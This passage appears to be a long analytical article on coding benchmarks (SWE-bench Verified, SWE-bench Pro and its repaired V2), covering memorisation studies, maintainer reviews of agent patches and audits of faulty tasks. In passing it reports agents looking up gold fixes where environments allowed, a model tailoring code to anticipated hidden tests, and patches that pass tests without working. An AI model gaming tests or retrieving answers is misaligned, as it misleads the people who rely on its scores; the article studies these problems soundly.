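While working on the task, GPT-5.2 wrote that the `edit_only` parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". It noted that the code was a development version of 4.1, and decided to add the parameter because hidden tests would check the new behaviour. Django did introduce it in version 4.1.

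OpenAI thinks this knowledge came from Django's release notes. GPT-5.2 still had to write the code, but it would probably have failed the tests without knowing the name. This is therefore the clearest published case in which memory seems to have changed a result.

The 31 tasks make up 6.2% of Verified. OpenAI does not report how many of them showed signs of memorisation, and GPT-5.2 may have passed some by guessing what the tests required. Even if memorisation explains all 31 passes, it could have raised the score by more than 6.2 percentage points, because it can also help a model pass fair tasks it would otherwise fail. Memorising fixes for the unfair tasks can lift a score above the apparent ceiling of 83.6%.

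### Naming the faulty file

Several researchers have tested for memorisation by giving a model only the issue and asking which file contains the bug. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models the project's name and the issue text, but no code or list of files. An answer counted as correct if it exactly matched the path of a file the gold patch edits. OpenAI's o3 had the highest accuracy on Verified, at 76%.

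Some files are easy to guess from the issue, so naming the right file doesn't prove that a model memorised the fix. In one scikit-learn task, the user reports that `RidgeClassifierCV` rejects an option, and includes a short program that imports the class from `linear_model`. A programmer who knows the library would look in the file for ridge models in the `linear_model` folder, without having seen the fix.

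Liang and colleagues therefore tried other sets of tasks too. The table shows the results for the two models that did best on Verified.

| Tasks | Number | o3 | Claude 4 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 76% | 73% |
| Other tasks from SWE-bench Full | 200 | 69% | 71% |
| More recent issues from the same projects | 217 | 59% | 56% |
| Issues from other popular Python projects | 245 | 55% | 56% |

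The last row comes from projects such as NumPy, pandas and PyTorch, which the models probably also saw many times in training. (The paper's text gives their highest score as 53%, but its chart shows the figures above.) So general familiarity with a famous project seems to be enough to find the right file more than half the time.

Both models did at least 10 points better on old SWE-bench issues than on recent issues from the same projects, which familiarity with the projects doesn't easily explain. OpenAI's screening for clear descriptions can't be the reason, because the 200 tasks from SWE-bench Full are not in SWE-bench Verified, the screened set. The gap also remains after removing issues that mention file paths or import statements, with o3 scoring 63% on the tasks from Full and 50% on the recent ones.

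Even this gap doesn't prove that the models memorised the fixes. Projects add and rename files, so a model's training data may cover a project's older file layout better than its current one. The recent issues may also be harder.

In another test, Liang and colleagues removed the functions that the gold patch changes, gave the model the rest of the file and the issue, and asked it to write the missing functions. They measured what share of the five-token sequences in its answer also appear in the developers' fixed version. For Claude 4 Opus, the overlap was 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 18.2% on recent issues from the same projects.

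A bug fix usually leaves most of a function unchanged, so much of this overlap could come from remembering the old code. To check, Liang and colleagues also compared the answers with the buggy version. On Verified, the Claude models' answers were only a few percentage points closer to the fixed version. On the recent issues, most models' answers were closer to the buggy version. This points to some memory of the fixes and a much stronger memory of the surrounding code.

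### What a list of files changes

Prathifkumar and colleagues ran the file-finding test with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Verified, on five other Python projects from BeetleBox, a dataset of bugs, and on SWE-rebench, a benchmark that regularly adds new tasks. They report that the models were six times better at finding the edited files on Verified.

That figure compares how often models name every file that the fix edits on Verified and on BeetleBox. Most fixes in Verified edit a single file, while those in BeetleBox seem to edit several, so this measure favours Verified. If naming one correct file is enough, the models did less than twice as well on Verified as on BeetleBox.

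Prathifkumar and colleagues repeated the test with a list of the project's files. The table shows how often Claude 3.7 Sonnet named at least one correct file.

| Tasks | Issue only | Issue and list of files |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71% | 82.4% |
| BeetleBox | 44.6% | 59.8% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 38.5% | 81.7% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 30% | 70% |

Without the list of files, the model scored more than 30 points lower on the January tasks than on Verified, but with the list it did about as well on both. Its main advantage on Verified over these tasks was therefore that it already knew the file names. An agent can list a repository's files within seconds, so this knowledge adds little to its resolve rate. The gap with BeetleBox remained even with the list, and memory of the tasks could be part of the reason.

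### Scores on newer tasks

If memory raises scores on SWE-bench, agents should do worse on bugs that developers fixed after the model's training ended. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-bench Goes Live!*, built SWE-bench-Live to test this. Its first release had 1,319 tasks from 93 Python projects, all based on issues from January 2024 to April 2025. The scaffold OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19.25% of them, compared with 43.20% of SWE-bench Verified under the same settings.

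Unfamiliar projects explain little of the difference. Of the new tasks, 216 come from eight projects that are also in SWE-bench. The agent solved 22.96% of these, compared with 18.89% of the others. With so few tasks, the four-point gap could be due to chance. Familiarity could also have helped a little, particularly since the SWE-bench projects are larger and should be harder to work on.

That leaves a difference of 20 points between old and new issues from mostly the same projects. Memorisation could explain it, but so could the way the tasks were made. OpenAI's reviewers screened Verified by hand, but nobody did this for SWE-bench-Live. GPT-4o scored about twice as high on Verified as on Full, which is about the same ratio as between the old and new issues here. The new tasks also need larger fixes, with a median of 24 changed lines compared with about 15 in Full.

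Comparing older and newer tasks within SWE-bench-Live is fairer, because Zhang and colleagues built them all the same way. According to Prathifkumar and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's training data ends in November 2024, so the model could have seen many of the fixes from 2024 but none from 2025. Its success rate dipped slightly on tasks from the last quarter of 2024 and recovered on those from the first quarter of 2025. If merely having a fix in the training data helped much, the rate should have fallen on the 2025 tasks.

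However, this doesn't rule out memorised fixes on SWE-bench itself. Models tend to memorise text that appears often in their training data, and people have been copying SWE-bench's tasks into datasets, papers and published agent runs since 2023. A bug fix from 2024, by comparison, may appear only a few times.

Chen and colleagues more recently found an even larger gap. GPT-5.4-mini solved 17.27% of 110 SWE-rebench tasks from March 2026, all created after the model's release, compared with 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified. But the newer tasks may also be harder, so the gap does not measure how much the model memorised.

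### Disguising the repository

Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by disguising the Verified tasks instead of replacing them. Their system rewords the issue and renames the project's files, classes and functions, so Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. It also reorders definitions within files and rewrites code near the bug without changing its behaviour. The bug and the grading tests stay the same, and the system translates the agent's patch back into the original names before grading.

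The disguise lowered the scores of all three models that attempted the whole benchmark. DeepSeek-v4-Flash fell from 72.8% to 66.8%, GPT-5.1 from 44.6% to 36.2%, and GPT-5.4-mini from 46.8% to 35.6%. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, which attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of memorisation, fell by 14.4 points. Renaming had the largest effect, lowering the first three models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points on its own, while rewording the issue lowered them by at most 2 points.

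Some of these losses have causes other than memorised fixes. A model familiar with Django can navigate its code quickly, and the disguise removes that advantage too. On one Django task, an agent took 37 actions in the original repository and 217 in the disguised one, but submitted the same patch both times. Some of the new names may also be misleading, such as `LedgerSuite` for `QuerySet`, which has nothing to do with ledgers.

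Chen and colleagues argue that the disguise doesn't make tasks harder in itself, because GPT-5.4-mini scored 17.27% on the 110 new tasks both with and without it. This is weak evidence, because that score is only 19 solved tasks. If the disguise had reduced the score by the same proportion as on Verified, the model would have solved 14 or 15, and a difference of four or five tasks could easily be chance. The drop of 6 to 11 points is better read as the combined effect of memorised fixes, familiarity with the projects and harder-to-read code.

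Another way to estimate the effect is to leave out the tasks that models seem to have memorised. When *BenchChecker* (2026) does this for the top ten submissions on the Verified leaderboard, their scores fall by up to 11.8%. This appears to be a relative figure, so a score of 78% would drop to about 69%. The drop is less than 10% on tasks that take a developer under an hour, and more than 20% on tasks that take one to four hours. That makes sense, because an agent gains more from remembering a fix that it would struggle to work out. But the larger figure is based on few tasks, because Verified has only 45 that take over an hour.

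### The case against memorisation

Ofir Press, a co-author of SWE-bench, rejects the claim that public data makes the benchmark invalid. In a social media post, Press (2026) argues that models don't memorise the answers, because scores on such benchmarks start near 0%. Claude 2 solved under 2% of SWE-bench Full in 2023, even though the fixes were already public.

This is a good argument against the idea that models can solve the tasks just because the fixes are somewhere in their training data. But it is weak evidence about later models, which memorise more and whose training data is more likely to include the tasks themselves. Liang and colleagues also gave models only the code just before each change and asked them to continue it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reproduced at least one changed passage exactly on 12.1% of Verified tasks, and Claude 4 Opus did so on 31.6%. Some of the passages are short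 enough to guess, but the increase shows that results from early models may not hold for newer ones. Three OpenAI chat models all scored between 17% and 19%, so the rise was not universal.

The system card for Claude Mythos Preview contains the most detailed defence of a high score. Anthropic used a Claude model to compare every patch with the gold patch and estimate the probability that it was memorised. The model looked for signs such as identical code where other solutions were possible, or distinctive comments that matched the original. Anthropic told it to ignore similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A separate check looked for copied comments.

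If any model's attempt at a task looked memorised, Anthropic removed that task for all models, and it repeated the comparison at every level of strictness. At its reference setting, which removed 8–15% of the tasks in each benchmark, Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. The lead on Verified had been 13.1 points, so at least 9.6 remained. Anthropic concludes that memorisation does not explain the improvement, and says the model also improved on private benchmarks that are not in any training data.

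The screening found signs of memorisation. As Anthropic put the suspicious tasks back, the older models' scores fell, while Mythos Preview's stayed about the same. Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos Preview may have memorised some of the harder tasks, which the older models could not solve on their own. In another case, memory may not have affected the result, because the model built and tested its own solution before it seemed to recall the original and reproduced its exact helper functions.

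Anthropic's evidence that Mythos Preview is better than its predecessors is fairly strong. It is weaker support for the score of 93.9%, because if all the models benefit from memorisation to a similar degree, the lead stays the same even though every score is too high. The screening also relies on memorised patches looking like the original fix. A model that had memorised only the name `edit_only` and wrote the rest of the code itself would probably pass the screening, even though that name could decide whether it solved the task.

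## What project maintainers would merge

An agent can work out a fix on its own, pass every test, and still write code that the project would reject. Maintainers also care whether a change fits the rest of the code and whether other people can read and maintain it. METR's maintainer study, published in March 2026, measured how much these criteria change scores on SWE-bench Verified.

### How the maintainers reviewed the patches

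METR recruited two active maintainers from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 patches, of which 265 had passed the tests. The patches were for the 95 Verified tasks from these projects and came from runs that Epoch AI had already done with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

METR uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project as it stood at the time of the bug. The maintainers then accepted the patch or requested changes, as they would for a real pull request. They knew that humans had written some of the patches, but METR did not tell them which. It also asked them not to reject a patch for lacking new tests, because nobody had prompted the agents to write any.

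The same maintainer often reviewed several patches for one task, which could have made the later reviews harsher or more lenient. METR looked for this effect and found no sign of it.

The maintainers' score for a model is the share of tasks on which its patch passed the tests and a maintainer accepted it. METR counted patches that failed the tests as rejected because it found valid patches among them on only one of the 27 tasks it checked.

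### The gap between the two scores

Some maintainers are strict, and two may disagree about the same patch. To measure this, METR also had them review 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged years earlier. They accepted only 68%. On average they rated the human patches about 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the rejections were probably over minor problems.

METR therefore divides each model's score by 68%. If the maintainers accept a model's patches on 34% of the tasks, its adjusted score is 34 / 68, or 50%, meaning it produces an acceptable patch half as often as the original developers did. The automated scores need no adjustment, since all the human patches pass the tests.

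After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were on average 24.2 percentage points below the automated ones (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points without it. These two gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and satisfied the maintainers on about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. So the maintainers accepted about 40% of the AI patches that had passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human ones. METR says that roughly half of the passing patches would not be merged, even allowing for strict reviewers.

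The gap is less certain than the standard error suggests, because METR calculated that error as if the 68% acceptance rate for human patches were exact. With only 47 human patches, the true rate could plausibly be from 54% to 80%. That would put the gap between about 16 and 29 points, which is still large.

The comparison with human patches is also unequal. The original developers could revise their work after feedback, while the agents had one attempt. The maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches, since that code is now in their projects. METR does not claim that agents are incapable of passing review, and says better prompting could probably fix many of the problems.

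The gap may be wider on larger tasks. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier and much smaller study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of 18 tasks, but METR's own reviewers judged none of the patches they inspected ready to merge. The human solutions to those tasks changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the later study.

### Wrong patches and badly written ones

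The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches failed on *core functionality*, meaning they didn't fix the issue or contained bugs. Others broke unrelated code. Most of the rest had poor *code quality*, such as being verbose or ignoring the project's conventions.

A patch that passes the tests but doesn't work or breaks something else is a false pass. Maintainers also reject patches for poor code quality, but such a patch may do everything the user asked and so be correctly passed, which means the 24-point gap is not an estimate of grading errors. If a tenth to a fifth of passing patches are wrong, as the automated studies suggest, they would account for only about a sixth to a third of the maintainers' rejections. The maintainers could have found more bugs than those studies did, but they had no automated checks to run and had to judge the code by reading it.

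*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a patch that works but that a maintainer would still reject. The task is to add a function, `LOG_WARNING`, that prints to standard error in a C++ project, and to use it for every warning. For warnings with several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the others directly to standard error. The output is the same for now as if every line used the function, but if someone later changes where `LOG_WARNING` prints, only the first line of these warnings will go to the new place.

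Other cases are harder to classify. *SWE-Gate* (2026) presents a benchmark with separate tests for requirements that maintainers raised during review. In an example from the Python library Pydantic, a patch can add the feature that the pull request is about and still fail a compatibility requirement. Whether the patch is wrong depends on whether a competent programmer should have known about the requirement.

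The reasons for rejection changed from one model to the next. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but also more that passed the tests and failed on core functionality. Claude 4 Opus had only slightly more patches accepted than 3.7 Sonnet, but on many tasks where 3.7 Sonnet had failed the tests, Opus passed them and fell short only on code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Claude models.

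The Claude models improved between 3.7 Sonnet and 4 Opus, but the share of accepted patches barely reflects this. A maintainer can ask for changes to a working patch in the wrong style, which is usually much less trouble than finding out that a patch doesn't work.

### Whether the gap is growing

Automated scores also rose faster than the maintainers' scores. METR fitted a straight line to each and found that the slopes differed by 9.6 percentage points a year, with a standard error of 5.5. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 20, so the true difference could be zero. METR's figures imply that automated scores rose by about 28 points a year and the maintainers' adjusted scores by about 18.

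The result depends heavily on the choice of data. In the table, a positive difference in trend means that the maintainers' scores rose more slowly. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Data | Gap in points | Difference in trend, points a year |
|---|---|---|
| All five models | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| All five, without the adjustment | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| Leading models only | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
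| scikit-learn tasks only | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx tasks only | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest tasks only | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

The gap is large in every row, but the difference in trend is not reliable. That difference shrinks by more than half without GPT-5, the only model in the sample that was not among the leaders on the benchmark when the model was released. On scikit-learn, the difference has the opposite sign, although that could be chance.

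The unadjusted difference of 15.5 points is statistically significant, but part of it comes from how strict the maintainers are. If agents improved until their patches were as good as the human ones, their automated score would reach 100% but their unadjusted score from maintainers would reach only 68%, so the gap would grow even though the agents had caught up. METR regards the whole trend result as weak evidence.

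### The claim that models stopped improving

Entropic Thoughts' blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* draws a much stronger conclusion from the same data, that language models had not improved at programming for over a year. It accepts that there may have been a step up in late 2024, but finds no sign that merge rates have risen since early 2025.

The post compares how well a rising line, a single step up and a flat line predict the maintainers' scores. The calculation leaves out each of the five models in turn, fits each shape to the other four scores, and predicts the missing one. The average squared error was 0.0129 for the rising line, 0.0117 for the step and 0.0100 for the flat line, which correspond to typical misses of 11.4, 10.8 and 10.0 percentage points.

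These differences are tiny for a test with five data points. The method also puts the rising line at a disadvantage, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out eight months before any of the others. When that model is left out, the line is fitted to four models released within about seven months of each other and then extended back to predict it, so a small error in the slope becomes a large error in the prediction.

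The flat line came out ahead, which is a reason to doubt the test. A flat line means no improvement at all, even between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where METR found a large improvement and the post identifies a possible step. If the test can't detect that improvement, it can't rule out a smaller one during 2025.

METR's sample is too small to show whether merge rates rose as fast as test scores. Of the 95 tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's patches passed the tests on 51 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's on 63, a rise of about 13 percentage points. The margin of error on the difference between two models' adjusted maintainers' scores is about 18 points, or somewhat less because the models attempted the same tasks.

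Readers who replied to the post also objected to the mixture of models, since GPT-5 is the only one from OpenAI and comes near the end of the series. The mixture affects the trend in METR's estimates of the task length at which each model succeeds half the time. By the maintainers' standard, these lengths were 6 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 4 for Claude 4 Opus, 2 for GPT-5 and 8 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The estimates are very noisy and don't rise steadily, but the newest model did best.

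The post is right that METR's data do not show a clear rise in merge rates during 2025. But the data don't rule out a rise, and merge rates reflect only one part of programming ability.

### Evidence on newer models

The newest model METR tested, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, came out in September 2025, and many programmers think agents improved sharply soon afterwards. *November Inflection* (2026), an article on software author Martin Fowler's website, describes November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, as an important point in AI-assisted programming, based on experience rather than measurement. Entropic Thoughts acknowledges such reports in a postscript, but replies that people had said the same throughout 2025 and that nobody had measured merge rates as carefully for later models.

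METR does not seem to have repeated the study. *Notes*, its index of short research updates, lists no follow-up as of mid-November 2026.

FrontierCode, the benchmark with the `LOG_WARNING` task, is the closest thing to a replacement for SWE-bench. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, worked with maintainers of 36 projects to create 150 tasks and write down what would make a patch mergeable. Tests and language models then check each patch against these criteria. A patch that fails any essential criterion scores zero, and other patches get a score that also reflects their style. In June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on all the tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50.

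These scores are far below the 88.6% that Anthropic reported for the same model on Verified, but Lu and colleagues also chose the tasks to be difficult. The low scores show room for improvement by this standard, but not whether newer models have narrowed the gap that METR found.

*Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2026) compared older and newer models on the same tasks. On SWE-bench Lite, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 133 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 108. On the 71 tasks that both solved, tools that scan code for security and maintenance problems found no significant difference in quality. A comparison of two DeepSeek models had the same result. This fits the idea that models are improving faster at passing tests than at writing clean code. But one of the tools found no difference between most pairs of patches, so it may not detect the faults that maintainers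 complain about.

Real merge records seem to offer a more direct test. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) studied what happened when a US government order cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days in June 2026. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 10.8 points lower on SWE-bench Pro. Among 297 of them, the share of pull requests merged within a week was only 1.4 points higher when they had Fable 5 (95% confidence interval −1.4 to 4.3). The share did not rise significantly after five other model upgrades either.

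However, in a sample of 2,019 pull requests, developers had merged 95% themselves. Before the upgrades, about 94% were already merged within a week, which left little room for a rise. Hua suggests that developers mostly give agents tasks the older models could already do. The result is a reason not to treat a benchmark gain as a gain in finished work, but it is weak evidence of what an independent maintainer would accept.

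Even a merge doesn't prove that a patch works. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of agents' attempts to speed up slow code, reports measurements of 30 merged fixes. Eighteen met the study's standard for a real improvement, while nine brought no significant gain or made the code slower.

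## The successor, SWE-bench Pro, and its repair

Of the 500 tasks in Verified, 161 need only one or two changed lines. In September 2025, Scale AI, a company that sells training data and evaluations to AI developers, published a harder successor. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, and 731 of the tasks are public. The gold patches change an average of 107.4 lines across 4.1 files, and Scale estimates that some tasks would take a professional hours or days.

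### What Scale AI changed

The tasks cover Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript instead of Python alone. Each project supplies roughly 50 to 100 tasks, so no project dominates the score as Django does in Verified.

Pro also gives the agent much more information. One task comes from Open Library, the Internet Archive's book catalogue, whose developers wanted to look up a book in Google Books when Amazon had no record of it. A problem statement, written like an issue, explains why this would help. A list of requirements sets out what the tests check. For example, if Google Books returns several results for one ISBN, the program must log a warning and skip the book. Where the tests call new functions or classes, a third part lists their names and inputs. An agent given such a list of names would have known to write `get_annotation` in the pylint task from Verified.

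Without the requirements and the list of names, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, and Claude Opus 4.1's fell from 22.7% to 8.2%. Deng and colleagues attribute this to false failures, because the tests accept only a narrow range of solutions. But the requirements also give the agent part of the solution, such as the files to change and the function to write in the Open Library task. A pass on Pro is therefore better evidence that an agent can implement a detailed specification than that it can work out from a user's complaint what needs to be done.

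Scale tried to prevent memorisation in two ways. It took the public tasks from projects with copyleft licences such as the GPL, which generally require anyone who distributes software built on the code to release it on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected these licences to discourage companies from training on the code, but it is still on the web, where companies can collect it despite the licence. Scale also kept two sets of tasks private, one of 858 tasks from other open-source projects and one of 276 from the commercial code of 18 startups.

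OpenAI recommended Pro in February 2026, when it stopped reporting scores on Verified. Its memory probes had found some contamination in Pro too, but the cases were rarer and milder, and no model reproduced a complete gold patch. The Center for AI Safety also moved its public dashboard of model scores to Pro, according to its paper *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

### The rise from 23.3% to 80.3%

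According to OpenAI, the best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. GPT-5 scored 23.3% at medium effort, in runs that Scale limited to 50 turns and $2. R&D World's table of results lists 80.3% as Anthropic's own score for Claude Mythos 5.

The limits on the early runs lowered the first score considerably. With the same limits, GPT-5 at high effort scored 25.9% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 17.6%. Scale Labs' leaderboard, *SWE-Bench Pro*, lists the two models at 41.8% and 42.7% in runs with no cost limit and up to 250 turns. Measured from GPT-5's 41.8%, the rise is 38.5 points instead of 57.

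The score at the other end also came from a different setup. Scale has not published a run of Mythos 5, and the highest score in its own runs is 61.5%, for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. *SWE-bench Pro*, a guide by Morph, which sells coding tools, reports that GPT-5.2 Codex scored 56.4% in its developer's setup and 41.0% in Scale's. Some agents also scored higher by looking up the fixes, which the original environments allowed.

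Scores are lower on the startups' private code. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 51.5% there, 10 points below its public score. In the early runs, Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 22.7% to 17.8% and GPT-5 from 23.3% to 14.9%. Agents can't memorise or look up unpublished fixes, so memorisation and retrieval on the public tasks could explain these gaps. But the private tasks may also be harder, and no one outside Scale can check whether they are.

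### OpenAI's audit of July 2026

OpenAI then examined Pro much as it had examined Verified. An automated filter read each task's instructions and tests, along with models' attempts to solve it, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. OpenAI reviewed these in two ways:

- AI agents investigated each task several times. They could run the tests and read the project's code. A researcher read their summaries, made the final decision, and judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
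- Five experienced software engineers reviewed each task. They judged 249 broken, or 34.1%.

OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%. It sorted the defects into four kinds. Three cause false failures: tests that require particular details of the code, instructions that leave out behaviour the tests check, and misleading instructions that point the agent towards the wrong behaviour. The first two had already been found in Verified. The fourth kind, tests that cover too little of the requested change, causes false passes.

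Low-coverage tests account for the largest difference between the reviews. The engineers chose them as the main defect in about 69 tasks (9.4% of the benchmark), while the agents did so in about 30 (4.1%). That difference of 39 tasks is most of the overall gap of 49, though the two groups sometimes put the same task in different categories.

The engineers may also have been stricter than the agents about vague instructions. They first judged each task from its description, tests and gold patch, while the agents could search the project for conventions that settled an ambiguity. The engineers then saw the automated analysis, which could have made them more inclined to call a task broken. However, "not broken" was never their most common label for a flagged task, so they rarely thought the agents had called a sound task broken. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed,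 so both counts could be too low.

The high scores on Pro are hard to explain if all these defects are real and the tested agents had no outside help. Not counting the low-coverage tasks, the agents' review found about 170 tasks whose instructions or tests could make a correct patch fail. If those were impossible, the highest fair score would be about 77%. Mythos 5 scored 80.3%, so it passed at least about 26 of them, by guessing the requirements, remembering the fix or finding it.

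Others had also found problems with Pro's tests. Morph reports that in May 2026 Datacurve, the company behind a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, found that the tests accepted wrong implementations 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. In one task from the music server Navidrome, the instructions require a function to return an empty value, but the official test requires "1".

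OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of Pro and now wants experienced developers to write new tasks specifically for testing models. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, replaced Pro with DeepSWE in its indices, according to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*.

### How Scale repaired the tasks

According to Morph, Scale released a repaired version of the public tasks on September 22, 2026. *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the paper describing the work, has authors from Scale and from Reflection AI, which develops its own models. They repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642 in the new version. In total, they repaired or discarded 480 tasks, or 66% of the original set.

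After two rounds of repairs, the team searched for the remaining defects with two automated audits. In the first, an AI agent compared each task's instructions with its tests and gold patch, and a person checked what it flagged. In the second, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 each attempted every task in two scaffolds, and another model judged whether the agent or the task was at fault for each failure. The second audit found 39 defective tasks that the first had missed, because some defects show up only when a capable agent writes a reasonable solution and the tests reject it.

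The two audits flagged 200 tasks, the same number that OpenAI's agents had judged broken, though they may not be the same tasks. Twenty-three software engineers spent 404 hours checking the flags, about two hours per task, each in a programming language they use professionally.

The engineers' main rule was that the instructions must state any behaviour that the gold patch adds and a hidden test checks, but not how the gold patch produces it. They didn't change tests to fit the instructions, and they generally discarded a task if its tests were at fault.

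A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch, then wrote a solution from the revised instructions alone. Scale kept the revision only if this solution passed the hidden tests. This is a much better check than asking a reviewer whether the instructions seem clear. Zheng, Shang and colleagues refined 102 tasks in their separate repair of Pro, relying instead on trial runs by models.

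### The defects and the rejected flags

About half of the 480 tasks (247) had a problem in the grading setup or the software environment. Scale repaired 228 of these and discarded 19. Many of the repairs were minor. For example, the grading program ran every test in a Go project when it needed only a few, so it could run out of memory or time. Such a fault would not necessarily have changed every agent's result, so the 66% is not the share of tasks that gave wrong grades.

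The next largest group, with 119 tasks repaired and 22 discarded, had tests that required something the instructions never stated. In one task, agents had to make the security scanner vuls list the applications installed on a Mac. If the scanner can't read an application's name, it uses the name of the application's folder. Two agent setups' solutions therefore reported `Sample.app`, but the hidden test expected `Sample`, because the gold patch removes the `.app` ending. After Scale added this detail to the instructions, all five systems it tried solved the task, which no earlier setup had solved.

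Thirty-four tasks had insufficient tests, and Scale discarded all but one. In a task from flipt, a program that turns software features on and off, the agent has to add a cache, which stores results for reuse. The tests check only what happens when something goes wrong, so a cache would pass even if its functions never stored or found anything. The engineers removed the task rather than write new tests.

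Another 22 tasks gave away part of the solution or the tests, and 15 had instructions that contradicted the tests. The last 21 fit none of these groups, and most of them were only reworded, which fixed no defect.

Unstated requirements, contradictions and insufficient tests account for 190 tasks, or 26% of the original benchmark. These are roughly the kinds of defect OpenAI looked for, and the share is close to the 27.4% from its agents' review. Scale's team knew of OpenAI's audit, but the agreement is still good evidence that about a quarter of the original tasks had such a defect.

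The engineers rejected the flags on 45 of the 200 tasks. Twenty-six of the rejected flags claimed that the instructions leaked the solution, while Scale repaired or discarded only 22 tasks for leakage. The first audit treated very long requirements as a sign of leakage, because they often described the gold patch step by step. But long requirements may also just state the behaviour that the tests check. A model is therefore useful for finding suspicious instructions, but a person still has to decide whether they give away the answer.

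### Scores on the repaired tasks

For the new scores, Scale blocked the agent's access to the web and removed the fixes from the projects' history. It applies the agent's patch to a fresh copy of the environment and runs the tests there, so nothing else the agent changed can affect the grade.

Claude Opus 5 solved 638 of the 642 tasks (99.4%). Scale also reports scores on a Hard split of 51 tasks, which it selected mainly because at least two of five model families had failed them. Opus 5 solved 50 of these (98.0%). The table shows some of the 11 systems Scale tested.

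| Model | All 642 tasks | Hard split |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.1% | 92.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 88.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.9% | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.9% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.2% | 88.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 87.2% | 52.9% |

Morph found no score for Opus 5 on the original tasks, but it lists scores reported by the developers for some of the other models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 64.6% and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 63.2%, so each did about 30 points better on V2.

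Removing tasks explains only part of the increase. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 64.6% on the original benchmark corresponds to about 472 solved tasks. Even if it had failed all 89 discarded tasks, removing them would have raised its score only to 73.5%. It solved about 613 of the remaining tasks, at least 141 more than before. Different effort settings and scaffolds could account for some of the additional solves.

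The repairs matter too. Scale looked at 27 tasks with repaired instructions, including 18 that every earlier setup had failed. All the frontier systems now solve 15 of those 18. Opus 5 and the open model GLM-5.3 had also lost 44 runs because the grading program could not install the hidden tests when the agent had edited a file that those tests needed to change. With the new grading program, they lost none this way.

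Many failures on the original Pro therefore came from faults in the benchmark. Given a detailed specification, the strongest agents can reliably write changes of around a hundred lines across several files that pass the tests, without looking up the fix. The removal of hard tasks can't be the main reason for Opus 5's result, because it would have solved 638 of 731 tasks, or 87.3%, even if it had failed all 89 that were removed.

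The selection may still have favoured Opus 5 slightly, because Scale used Opus 5's failures to find faulty tasks. But Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3, which were not part of that audit, did almost as well. The Hard split may also be easier than its name suggests. Scale edited the instructions for 39 of the split's 51 tasks after choosing them, so some agents had probably failed because the original instructions lacked information.

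### Wrong patches, remembered fixes and larger tasks

A score of 99.4% probably includes some wrong patches that pass V2's tests. Scale confirmed that the gold patch passes every task and that an empty patch fails every task, but neither check shows whether the tests reject a patch that is nearly right. The stricter SWE-ABS tests had lowered scores on the original Pro too. Scale discarded 33 tasks for insufficient tests and added a check to one other, but OpenAI's engineers had put about 69 tasks in a similar category.

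Memorisation could also have raised the scores. The fixes are public and predate the models, and Scale acknowledges that blocking web access does not remove what a model learned in training. The private tasks would be a better test. If Opus 5 also scored close to 99% on the startups' code, after similar repairs and under the same rules, memorisation could not be the main reason for its success. Scale has not published such a result.

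Scale also owns the benchmark, and OpenAI had publicly advised against the original version, so Scale has an interest in showing that the repair worked. It has released the tasks and the grades for every run, so others can check much of the work, but they can't check the private tasks in the same way.

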